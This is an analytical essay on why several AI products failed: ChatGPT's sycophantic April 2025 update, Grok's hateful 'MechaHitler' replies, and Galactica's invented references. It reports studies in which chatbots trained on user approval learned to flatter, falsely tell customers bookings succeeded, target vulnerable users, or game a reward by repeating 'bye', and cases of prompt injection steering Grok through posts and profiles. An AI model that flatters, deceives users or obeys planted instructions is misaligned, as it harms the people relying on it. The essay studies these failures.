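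In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about training methods for language models, guessed more specifically that OpenAI had trained a program to predict users' ratings and that this program had proved too easy to exploit. When training involves several rewards, he argued, the model improves fastest on whichever is easiest to raise, and a reward for pleasing people is presumably easier to raise than one for being right.

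### Were the ratings new?

If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on ratings for years without trouble, the earlier ChatGPT would be an excellent comparator for the April version.

ChatGPT had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons long before the April failure. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes them as they appeared in May 2023, when pressing either one opened a box for written comments. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that it had collected ChatGPT answers users flagged as not factual, to help make GPT-4 invent less. In its first account of the April failure, the company said it regularly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models.

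Yet according to the second account, the update had "introduced" a reward signal based on this feedback. Some commentators, including a former OpenAI employee, took this to mean the company had never used the ratings as a reward before.

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had used the ratings in a weaker way until April. The ratings could, for instance, have helped engineers decide which answers to send to paid raters without directly rewarding the model. The 2023 document would fit this explanation, because it mentions the flagged answers together with "additional labeled comparison data" and doesn't make clear how much each contributed. Flags on false statements would also be a poor way to teach flattery, since they should, if anything, discourage a model from agreeing with mistakes.

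So the earlier ChatGPT is a counterexample only to the broad claim that any training on users' feedback will cause an outburst of flattery. It may still be true that a separate reward for popularity causes one if it is weighted heavily enough. To test that, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI first rewarded the model directly for good ratings and how much weight it gave them at each update.

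### Flattery without the new signal

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, is a more useful comparison because it predated the new reward signal. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced" than HH's. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. In March, Altman and other executives had already received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

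ChatGPT could therefore flatter people without the new signal, though the signal may have been necessary for the level of flattery in April. Without measurements of GG and HH on the same questions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of HH's flattery was new.

Sycophancy was also common outside OpenAI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

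Such comparisons would be more informative if companies disclosed how they used ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that Claude and Gemini have feedback buttons similar to ChatGPT's, so their makers may be training on ratings too. Companies also rank differently on sycophancy from study to study, which makes it hard to relate their rankings to their methods. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested ten models on conflicts at work and in private life, and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers about 40% of the time in one set of tests, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash about 17%. Apparently, a model can be good at telling people they were wrong in a quarrel but bad at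 sticking to a correct answer, or the reverse.

Experiments on reward signals give clearer evidence, because the researchers know what data produced those signals. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the human preferences that developers use for ordinary RLHF and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Reward models trained on such preferences sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a correct one.

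Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

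They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the others.

This study used no ratings from ChatGPT's users, so ordinary preference data can produce a reward signal that favors flattery. But the reward models favored the correction on most questions, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI's main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy.

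The second part of the experiment suggests another route to flattery. OpenAI did something similar with whole models when it chose HH from a handful of candidates partly because users liked it best. If some candidates flattered people more than others, and people enjoyed it, this choice would have favored a more flattering model even if training had used no ratings. This is a guess, because nobody has published measurements of the rejected candidates, but it would explain how GG could have become sycophantic before the new signal existed.

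### Experiments with users' approval

Ratings from ChatGPT's users may encourage sycophancy more than ratings from paid staff do. A user who gives a thumbs-up is usually judging the answer to a question he wrote himself, often about his own ideas. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested after the April failure that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture but did not test it. They reason that a rater who shares the user's mistake will reward a model for repeating it, and that the user is the rater most certain to share it.

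There is better evidence that people reward flattery when discussing their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would have counted that model as an improvement.

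In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win users' approval. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

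Within a few rounds the model had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. When a booking failed, it told the customer that the booking had gone through. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character while treating everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy, the trained models often scored no worse than before.

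This was a strong warning, five months before the April update, that training on users' approval can produce extreme sycophancy, but it doesn't show that approval caused the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior and trained the model only on approval, whereas OpenAI combined the ratings with several other signals. The researchers did try adding ordinary safety data to the training, but it helped less than they expected.

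*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to OpenAI's situation. The researchers, who work at Meta, used real people's reactions to the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could mark a message with a heart, which they did about once in a thousand messages. The team trained a program to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

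| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is the kind of ablation that is missing for ChatGPT. As the weight on hearts went up, the chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its answers became less helpful by the company's own measure and its safety scores fell. The number of hearts rose most in emotional conversations, such as those about relationships. With the weight at 0.3, the chatbot also learned to exploit the reward by saying goodbye repeatedly, sometimes to people who had only typed gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" had received about twice as many hearts as the average message.

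Han and colleagues found that rewarding a chatbot for real users' approval changes its personality, and that giving this reward a modest weight can be much less harmful than giving it a larger one. The version with the modest weight said "bye" more often than the baseline but did not repeat it absurdly, as the version with the larger weight did. The study did not measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the more cheerful versions also agreed with users' mistakes.

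The fault a chatbot learns from ratings also depends on what people reward. Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, while OpenAI's staff complained that HH was too eager to keep them going. If HH learned this from the ratings, ChatGPT's users must have been rewarding something different from Meta's. But HH's eagerness may have come from another part of the update.

Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on a prediction of people's ratings, and it became less offensive. This doesn't show that training on ratings avoids flattery, because the researchers never measured whether the chatbot flattered anyone. Microsoft designed XiaoIce to keep people talking for as long as possible, but its researchers didn't measure flattery either.

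The ratings probably contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI pointed to user feedback in both of its accounts. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using this feedback, according to Georgetown Law. The *Times* found the same explanation inside the company. These sources are not independent of each other, but Meta's experiment supports them by isolating the effect of users' approval on tone, and people's preference for sycophantic answers is a reason to expect flattery in particular. It is still a close call because OpenAI has not published a comparison of HH with a version trained without the ratings.

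It is harder to judge whether the ratings alone would have been enough. OpenAI's second account implies that they were not. A chatbot that had a similar reward at a similar weight and still passed a test for sycophancy would refute the idea that ratings alone were enough, but no such chatbot is known. Memory and fresher data *may have contributed*, but the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's word.

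### Why nobody stopped the launch

None of this explains why OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts. According to the *Times*, the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, after it gave HH what the company calls a vibe check. The team thought HH praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong conversations.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

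The decision to launch anyway clearly contributed to the public failure, since HH would not have reached everyone in that form if OpenAI had listened to its testers. But it doesn't explain why HH flattered people. A company that fixed only how it decides what to launch might keep producing sycophantic models and catching them just before release, though that would still be a considerable improvement.

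OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy also helps to explain why it launched the model, but not why the model flattered users. The company's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

Such a test would probably have caught HH's flattery. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests missed much of what their models had learned, which is a reason for some doubt. But some of those models behaved badly only towards a few vulnerable users, while HH flattered people so indiscriminately that the public noticed almost immediately. The company was already comparing its models by numbers, so a poor score would also have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off. The lack of a test therefore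 *probably contributed* to the release.

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. How much difference this makes will depend on what the company is willing to give up. Altman said GG had also been too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it as the default because it did not want to lose the model's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions.

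## Did a few lines of instructions make Grok praise Hitler?

xAI ran the sort of experiment on Grok that is missing for ChatGPT's flattery. After the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025, the company removed parts of its instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. Those lines probably did trigger the outburst. But they told Grok to match the tone of the posts around it, so they could do this much harm only because some of those posts came from neo-Nazis and no filter stopped Grok's replies.

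### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominated the big Hollywood studios and that critics blamed them for "subversive" themes in films. It also blamed cuts by Trump and Musk for deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas, so it hadn't simply moved to the right. Then, at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added new lines to the system prompt it publishes. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes several of them, including the line about "politically incorrect" claims and an instruction to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased.

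According to xAI, the decisive change came at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when an update to code outside the model restored old instructions. The next day, a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died at a flooded summer camp "future fascists". Grok complained about people with "surnames like 'Steinberg'". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", as Czopek recounts. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a version of Hitler in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

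xAI disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 PM Pacific time on Tuesday. That agrees with Michigan Public, which reported that Grok's public text replies stopped that afternoon and that it posted only images for a while. The company released a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July, and apologized on the night of 11 to 12 July.

### Explanations that don't fit together

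The published lines were easy to suspect because anyone could read them. According to Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X*, they "seemed to set it off towards being MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was also that they were the cause, but he added a correction when xAI blamed different lines that had never appeared in its published prompts.

The first of the three lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In a statement reproduced by Engadget, xAI said these lines had led Grok to put being engaging above its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. TheBlaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* adds that the old instructions called for Grok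 to be "maximally based", slang for voicing unpopular opinions without apology. That phrase isn't in any of the three lines.

xAI also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Yet on the day of the apology, Musk posted that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). If the model had nothing to do with the problem, it is hard to see why it should have defeated hours of work on the prompt. Perhaps Musk meant Grok's politics in general and xAI meant one bad day. Otherwise one of them was wrong.

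Musk's earlier complaint, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", fits xAI's account better. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, and the name MechaHitler seems to have come from a user who offered it a choice of two names. But the same people were presumably on X the week before, so something must have made Grok more compliant overnight. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post would do that. Compliance also can't explain every reply, since Engadget reports that some contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

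### The line that everyone could read

The "politically incorrect" line had been public for about 31 hours when xAI's update went live, and the worst posts came after the update. So Grok had operated with that instruction for more than a day without calling itself MechaHitler.

After the outburst, xAI deleted the line from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that Grok 4's prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt with the same permission. Nobody reported another outburst like the one on 8 July in the days that followed. xAI had presumably ruled out the line as the cause by then, since restoring it would otherwise have been reckless.

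So the line was not enough by itself. It was probably not needed for Grok's milder antisemitism either, because the remarks about Hollywood came before xAI published it. The new lines may also have been unnecessary for the political tilt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted a programmer who attributed the tilt to them. The article's example was Grok's answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". But *No, Grok, No*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reproduced that exchange along with a user's remark that the published prompts hadn't changed.

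These timing arguments depend on when xAI started using the lines, which may not be when it published them. Willison notes that the company copied its prompts to the public site by hand. If the "politically incorrect" line went live on Friday, it could have prompted the remarks about Hollywood, but it would also have been in use for even longer before Grok called itself MechaHitler.

The line may have contributed to Grok's posts on 8 July, because it means much the same as the first of the three lines xAI blamed, and two such instructions could have a stronger effect than one.

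### 41 questions from *The New York Times*

*The New York Times* tested how much Grok's instructions affect its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through xAI's developer interface. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The model presumably stayed the same, so any change in the answers should have come from the prompt.

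Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version xAI sells to businesses doesn't have these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

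This is good evidence that the prompts contributed to Grok's political slant, but much weaker evidence that they made it praise Hitler. The Times could recreate only the prompts it had, and the published ones did not include the three lines xAI blamed. Answering a survey question also differs from replying in a thread full of neo-Nazis. If anything, the results count against the "politically incorrect" line as the main cause. On 8 July, the day of the outburst, Grok still answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. The 11 July version answered that there were two, after xAI had removed the line and told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media.

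### How good is xAI's ablation?

To run an ablation on instructions, engineers can take threads where the chatbot answered badly and regenerate the replies many times, with and without a particular line. If hateful replies are much rarer without the line, it contributed to them.

xAI said it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" of this kind. It named the method, quoted the lines and described what each was supposed to have done, which is more than Microsoft offered for Tay or Bing, or OpenAI for ChatGPT. But it published no figures. Outsiders don't know how many threads it tested, how it decided that a reply was bad, or whether removing one line was enough to stop the trouble. They also can't repeat the experiment exactly without the rest of the instructions.

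Even perfect data from varying the instructions on one model could not have supported the apology's claim that the model made no difference. Such data can show only which instructions matter for that model. To support the claim, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and threads to a different model and get the same hateful replies, and its statement mentions no such test.

Some evidence from outside xAI supports the company's explanation. Grok has a private tab, where people talk to it out of public view, and Zvi wrote that by all reports "the private Grok did not go insane, only the public one". KEYT reported that xAI froze the public account on Tuesday evening but left the private tab running, so the company evidently trusted it. If both used the same model, the cause must include something that only the public bot had. That could be its instructions, but it could also be the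 posts it read before replying. Bad replies in the private tab would also have been less visible, though many people would have been eager to publish one that week.

The comparison fails if the public bot was running a different model. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts about the results, suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. He cited the public Grok's answer to a question about Jeffrey Epstein, which it gave in the first person as if it were Musk, and the later discovery that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Read reported the theory in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, but nobody has confirmed it, and xAI's statement implies the opposite.

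The three lines probably contributed. The outburst began within hours of their return and, as far as anyone knows, did not affect the version of Grok that lacked them. The ablation also supports this explanation. Much of the evidence, including the time of the update, still depends on xAI's own account, but the explanation is better supported than one with no experiment behind it.

### Would the same lines corrupt another chatbot?

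Several people doubted that a prompt change alone could cause such behavior. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, wrote that no small change to the instructions could make other companies' models produce racism, Nazism or rape fantasies. Zvi was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar.

They may well be right, but neither reports having tried it. Someone could easily run the experiment by giving the instructions to several companies' models, adding the threads in which Grok misbehaved, and counting the hateful replies. If the other models produced none, that would refute the claim that the instructions alone were enough, and suggest that Grok's training had left it unusually easy to corrupt. If all of them produced hateful replies, xAI's claim that the model didn't matter would be much more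 plausible.

Both objections also came before xAI named its three lines, and they are stronger against the line that the press blamed. Permission to be politically incorrect is unlikely to make a well-behaved model praise Hitler. An instruction to reflect a post's tone when replying is more dangerous, because the post's author chooses the tone.

### What the instructions needed

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than the deleted line. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he compared relying on one line in the prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He said he would instead teach a model to avoid hateful replies during training, or at least run a program to detect hate speech.

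In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality*, Goedecke also guessed that training was the cause, because the behavior seemed too extreme for a prompt to produce. He argued that a base model contains many possible characters and that developers can't choose their traits separately. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on thousands of examples of insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis and give deceptive advice. A company that trains a model to be a little more right-wing might similarly end up with a more extreme model than it intended.

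There are signs that xAI was trying to do this. In June, Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. A *Business Insider* investigation, cited by CBS News, found that xAI had told the people who rate Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology". But xAI also told them in the same documents to avoid racism and antisemitism, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company had used the June statements in training by 8 July.

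Slow changes in training also can't explain why Grok changed overnight, but they could explain why it was vulnerable when the old instructions came back. Grok had said in May that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis killed six million Jews, and it made the Hollywood remarks about two days before the update, so training may have contributed by making it vulnerable beforehand. The Times got neutral answers from Grok without instructions, which is a reason not to make a stronger claim, though a model can be neutral by default and still be easy to lead into offensive answers.

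The evidence about live posts is better, because xAI's explanation depends on them. Grok can match a neo-Nazi's tone only if it reads what the neo-Nazi wrote. Willison warned in February 2025 that X was one of the most hostile environments imaginable for a chatbot that searches posts before it answers. A user had just posted hidden instructions together with a made-up word, and from then on Grok answered anyone who used that word with a haiku advertising the user's company's product. According to Walls, xAI made matters worse two days before the outburst by deleting lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results.

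Live text continued to cause bad answers after the apology. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by adding another instruction telling Grok not to trust other people's accounts of its identity.

A working filter would have limited the damage whatever the cause. Praise of Hitler by name is easy to recognize, and within an hour or so of disabling the bot, xAI announced measures to block hate speech, which suggests it could have had them earlier. Both the live posts and the inadequate filtering *probably contributed*. X already had hostile users and an audience when Tay was there, so xAI had good reason to expect both.

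### One employee's edit

xAI had already explained two failures in 2025 by an employee's change to the instructions. The first was the February line about Musk, Trump and misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the engineer who spoke for the company, blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and said Musk had not been involved.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball or posted a video of a cat. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, and it blamed the same change for replies that cast doubt on the Holocaust. It did not identify the person or publish the wording. Because the change was made at 3:15 AM Pacific time, many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa, but the timing is weak evidence.

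| Date | What changed | How it reached users, according to xAI | What xAI did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A line told Grok to ignore certain sources on Musk and Trump | An employee added it without asking anyone | Removed the line |
| May 2025 | An instruction about a political topic | An employee got round the code review | Added checks and monitoring; began publishing prompts |
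| July 2025 | Old instructions returned | An update to code outside the model | Removed the code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt |

An employee may have made both edits, and if so, the edits were the triggers. But every company has employees who sometimes make bad changes, so a good explanation has to cover how one person could alter what Grok told the public. In February, apparently nobody else had to approve a change. By May there was a review, but an employee could bypass it.

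xAI had also made quick changes to the prompt an ordinary way of working. Two days before the February line, it had patched the prompt to stop Grok from commenting that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. An employee who then added a line to protect the same two men may have thought he was doing what the company did anyway. For that reason, a second reviewer might not have stopped the February edit. A brief test would probably have stopped the one in May, since anyone who asked Grok a few questions about sport would have seen the problem. The lack of such a test *probably contributed* to the South African episode.

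After May, xAI promised stricter control of prompt edits, constant monitoring and public prompts. These were sensible remedies for a rogue employee, but in July the instructions came in through a code update. The published prompts didn't show them, so outsiders had no chance to object. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed that update or tried it on real threads first. Monitoring partly worked. X users had been the first to notice the problems in February and May, but xAI says its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If the company meant morning in California, though, at least three more hours passed before it disabled the bot.

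### Blaming users again in 2026

Around the start of 2026, people discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Masnick and Bode (2026) write that Musk at first joined in with a picture of himself, commenting "perfect". As criticism grew, he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". In July, xAI sued a user, when it was already facing lawsuits over such images.

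The people who asked for these pictures are responsible for them, and police have arrested some. But Musk's statement, like his "too compliant" remark of July 2025, doesn't explain why Grok carried out the requests. On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk and his companies over images of children in the state. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses them of ignoring warnings for years, including some from staff. If the state can prove that, the company had long known that safeguards were missing. The court has not yet ruled.

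In August 2026, Grok repeated inflammatory text that users had put in their profiles, falsely accusing Musk of a crime and calling for his assassination. Grok itself attributed this to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its operator. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) took its headline from that explanation. A chatbot can't inspect its own code, so its account of a fault is no better than a guess. This guess was plausible because the offending words were in the profiles.

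The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness to xAI by December 2024, so the failure was less unexpected than the word "glitch" suggests. He showed that planted text could control Grok's answers and single out particular people, because the system prompt included each user's name, handle and location. After he had answered the company's questions for several weeks, xAI closed all his reports as "Informational".

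## Why does the same fault sink one product and spare another?

Galactica and ChatGPT both invented facts, but only Galactica went offline. Gemini's image feature and Adobe's image generator, Firefly, made the same kind of absurd historical pictures, but Google stopped Gemini from drawing people while Adobe kept offering Firefly. In both pairs, the shared fault explains the bad output but not why the companies responded differently.

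Explanations of these cases can answer three separate questions: why the output was wrong, why it caused a scandal, and why the maker withdrew the product. A badly chosen setting may explain why a model invents references, but not why people forgave one company's invented references and not another's.

### Galactica and ChatGPT at launch

Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues predicted that language models would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". On launch day LeCun promised that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022).

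Meta did warn people that Galactica could hallucinate, or make things up. Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, wrote a year later that the demo had carried four disclaimers about this (reproduced in Willison, 2023). OpenAI gave a similar warning about ChatGPT but promised much less than Meta, describing ChatGPT as a "research preview" and asking users to report problems (OpenAI, 2022).

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
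|---|---|---|
| Offered as | A tool for finding, summarizing and writing science | A research preview of a model that holds conversations |
| Main audience | Scientists and students | Anyone |
| Warnings | Four disclaimers on the demo | A list of limitations in the announcement |
| Refusals | A filter that blocked certain topics | Training to decline inappropriate requests, plus a filter |
| RLHF | No | Yes |
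| Maker's reputation | Facebook's parent company, which many people distrusted | Less damaged, in Taylor's view |
| Early reaction | Prominent scientists called it dangerous | Complaints about errors, along with praise for its fluency |

Both companies warned about false answers, so a warning was not enough to protect a product. Galactica's filter may have made things worse. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that a computer scientist got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Yet the demo wrote an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space, according to MIT Technology Review.

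### Why Galactica invented references

Galactica was a base model, so it continued whatever text it received. When the blog AI Weirdness began a sentence about the approved medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings, Galactica completed it by listing leg ulcers and nerve pain. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to question false premises. In one example from its announcement, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, and ChatGPT replies that he died in 1506. An earlier OpenAI model answered the same question as if the premise were true. OpenAI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT corrected false premises in other questions.

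In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor gives a more specific reason for the false references, saying the team raised the demo's *temperature* to 0.7. Temperature controls how readily a model picks words other than the most likely one. The higher setting improved the prose but made the references less accurate.

A less likely word often does no harm in ordinary prose, because it may be a synonym, but a synonym in a paper's title usually produces a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. If a model had a 5% chance of getting each word of a ten-word title wrong, it would get the whole title right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

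Galactica was often wrong even in the tests that Taylor and colleagues published. The largest version named the right source for 52% of 644 machine-learning concepts and for 69% of 110 concepts from other fields. It also supplied the original reference for 37% of 1,869 passages from real papers. The best of three conventional search systems scored 31%, 17% and 8% on the same tests. These figures don't measure how often Galactica invented references, since a wrong answer could still be a real paper.

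Taylor's own account is the only evidence about the temperature setting, so we can say only that it *may have contributed*. He also admitted that his team of eight was overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". That helps explain how the demo went online in such a state, but not why people reacted to it so strongly.

### Why scientists reacted so strongly

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that Galactica cited papers that did not exist. He feared that such references would get into real articles, and then into others, and that researchers would receive credit for work they had never done. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that 85% of an article about him was false, and called the launch an "epochal event". The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), which collected these reactions, judged that the debate was less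 about the errors than about people using the output without checking it.

Other critics objected to how Meta had presented the model. The biologist Carl Bergstrom thought the root problem was that Meta had offered Galactica as a source of facts, according to an article reposted by World Culture Pictorial. AI Weirdness agreed, noting that other large language models had the same flaws but Meta had been "touting Galactica as a model that does work".

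This criticism suggests why ChatGPT met a milder reaction. Many of Galactica's first users could spot a false reference in their own field, and their careers depend on real ones. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem has no facts to check.

Pineau's complaint that the public had expected a product supports the same conclusion. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she said people had begun to think "you would use it to actually write your papers", which was never the intention. But LeCun had promised exactly that on launch day, and Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor popular with scientists, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau was probably right about the expectations, but Meta had helped to create them.

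Taylor put more weight on Meta's reputation. He doubted that a better model, or even RLHF, would have saved the Galactica demo, because people still associated the company with the 2016 election. But three months earlier, Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online despite its offensive and false remarks, so a bad reputation and false output together were not enough to force a withdrawal. Galactica promised scientific knowledge, whereas BlenderBot 3 offered conversation, and that difference seems the more likely reason for the scandal. The two products were quite different, though, so we can say only that Galactica's promise, like Meta's reputation, *may have contributed*.

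### Why Meta closed the demo

Meta gave no reason in its notice, and LeCun at first blamed casual misuse. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) confirms that some testers were adversarial, and Taylor complained that journalists had asked about subjects outside the model's domain. Misuse may explain the bears in space, but it doesn't explain Black's false references, because LeCun had advertised the scientific model as a tool for finding references.

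LeCun later blamed angry tweets, while Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had acted "to make sure that people were not misled". Both explanations may be true. But Taylor told Lambert that there was a story behind the closure that he wasn't sure he could tell, and that the "true reasons" would astonish people. He may have been exaggerating, but his remark suggests that the published reasons may be incomplete.

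Some later writers have treated the cause of the model's errors as the reason Meta closed the demo. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) write in the summary of *Galactica's dis-assemblage* that Meta had to withdraw it because of the model's "strong hallucinatory tendencies or underwhelming performances". Yet Meta left the same model, with the same tendencies, available for researchers to download. That fits Pineau's account, since researchers are less likely than the public to trust everything a model writes, but it also fits the possibility that Meta mainly wanted the criticism to stop.

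Meta's next release also fits either explanation. In February 2023 it released Llama only to researchers who filled out a form. When asked why, LeCun said people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a model available to everyone. The form limited who could use the model's mistakes to embarrass the company, but didn't prevent them.

### Was ChatGPT simply more accurate?

ChatGPT may have survived because it made things up less often than Galactica, but nobody seems to have measured how often either product did so at launch. Taylor and colleagues' paper on Galactica came out before ChatGPT did, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT contains no error rate.

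The available figures are inconclusive. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that measures how truthful a model's answers are, Galactica scored 26%, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model, and 19% for BLOOM, another open model. These scores give her claim some support, but ChatGPT was not in the comparison, 26% is a poor score, and the test doesn't ask for references. OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but did not quantify them.

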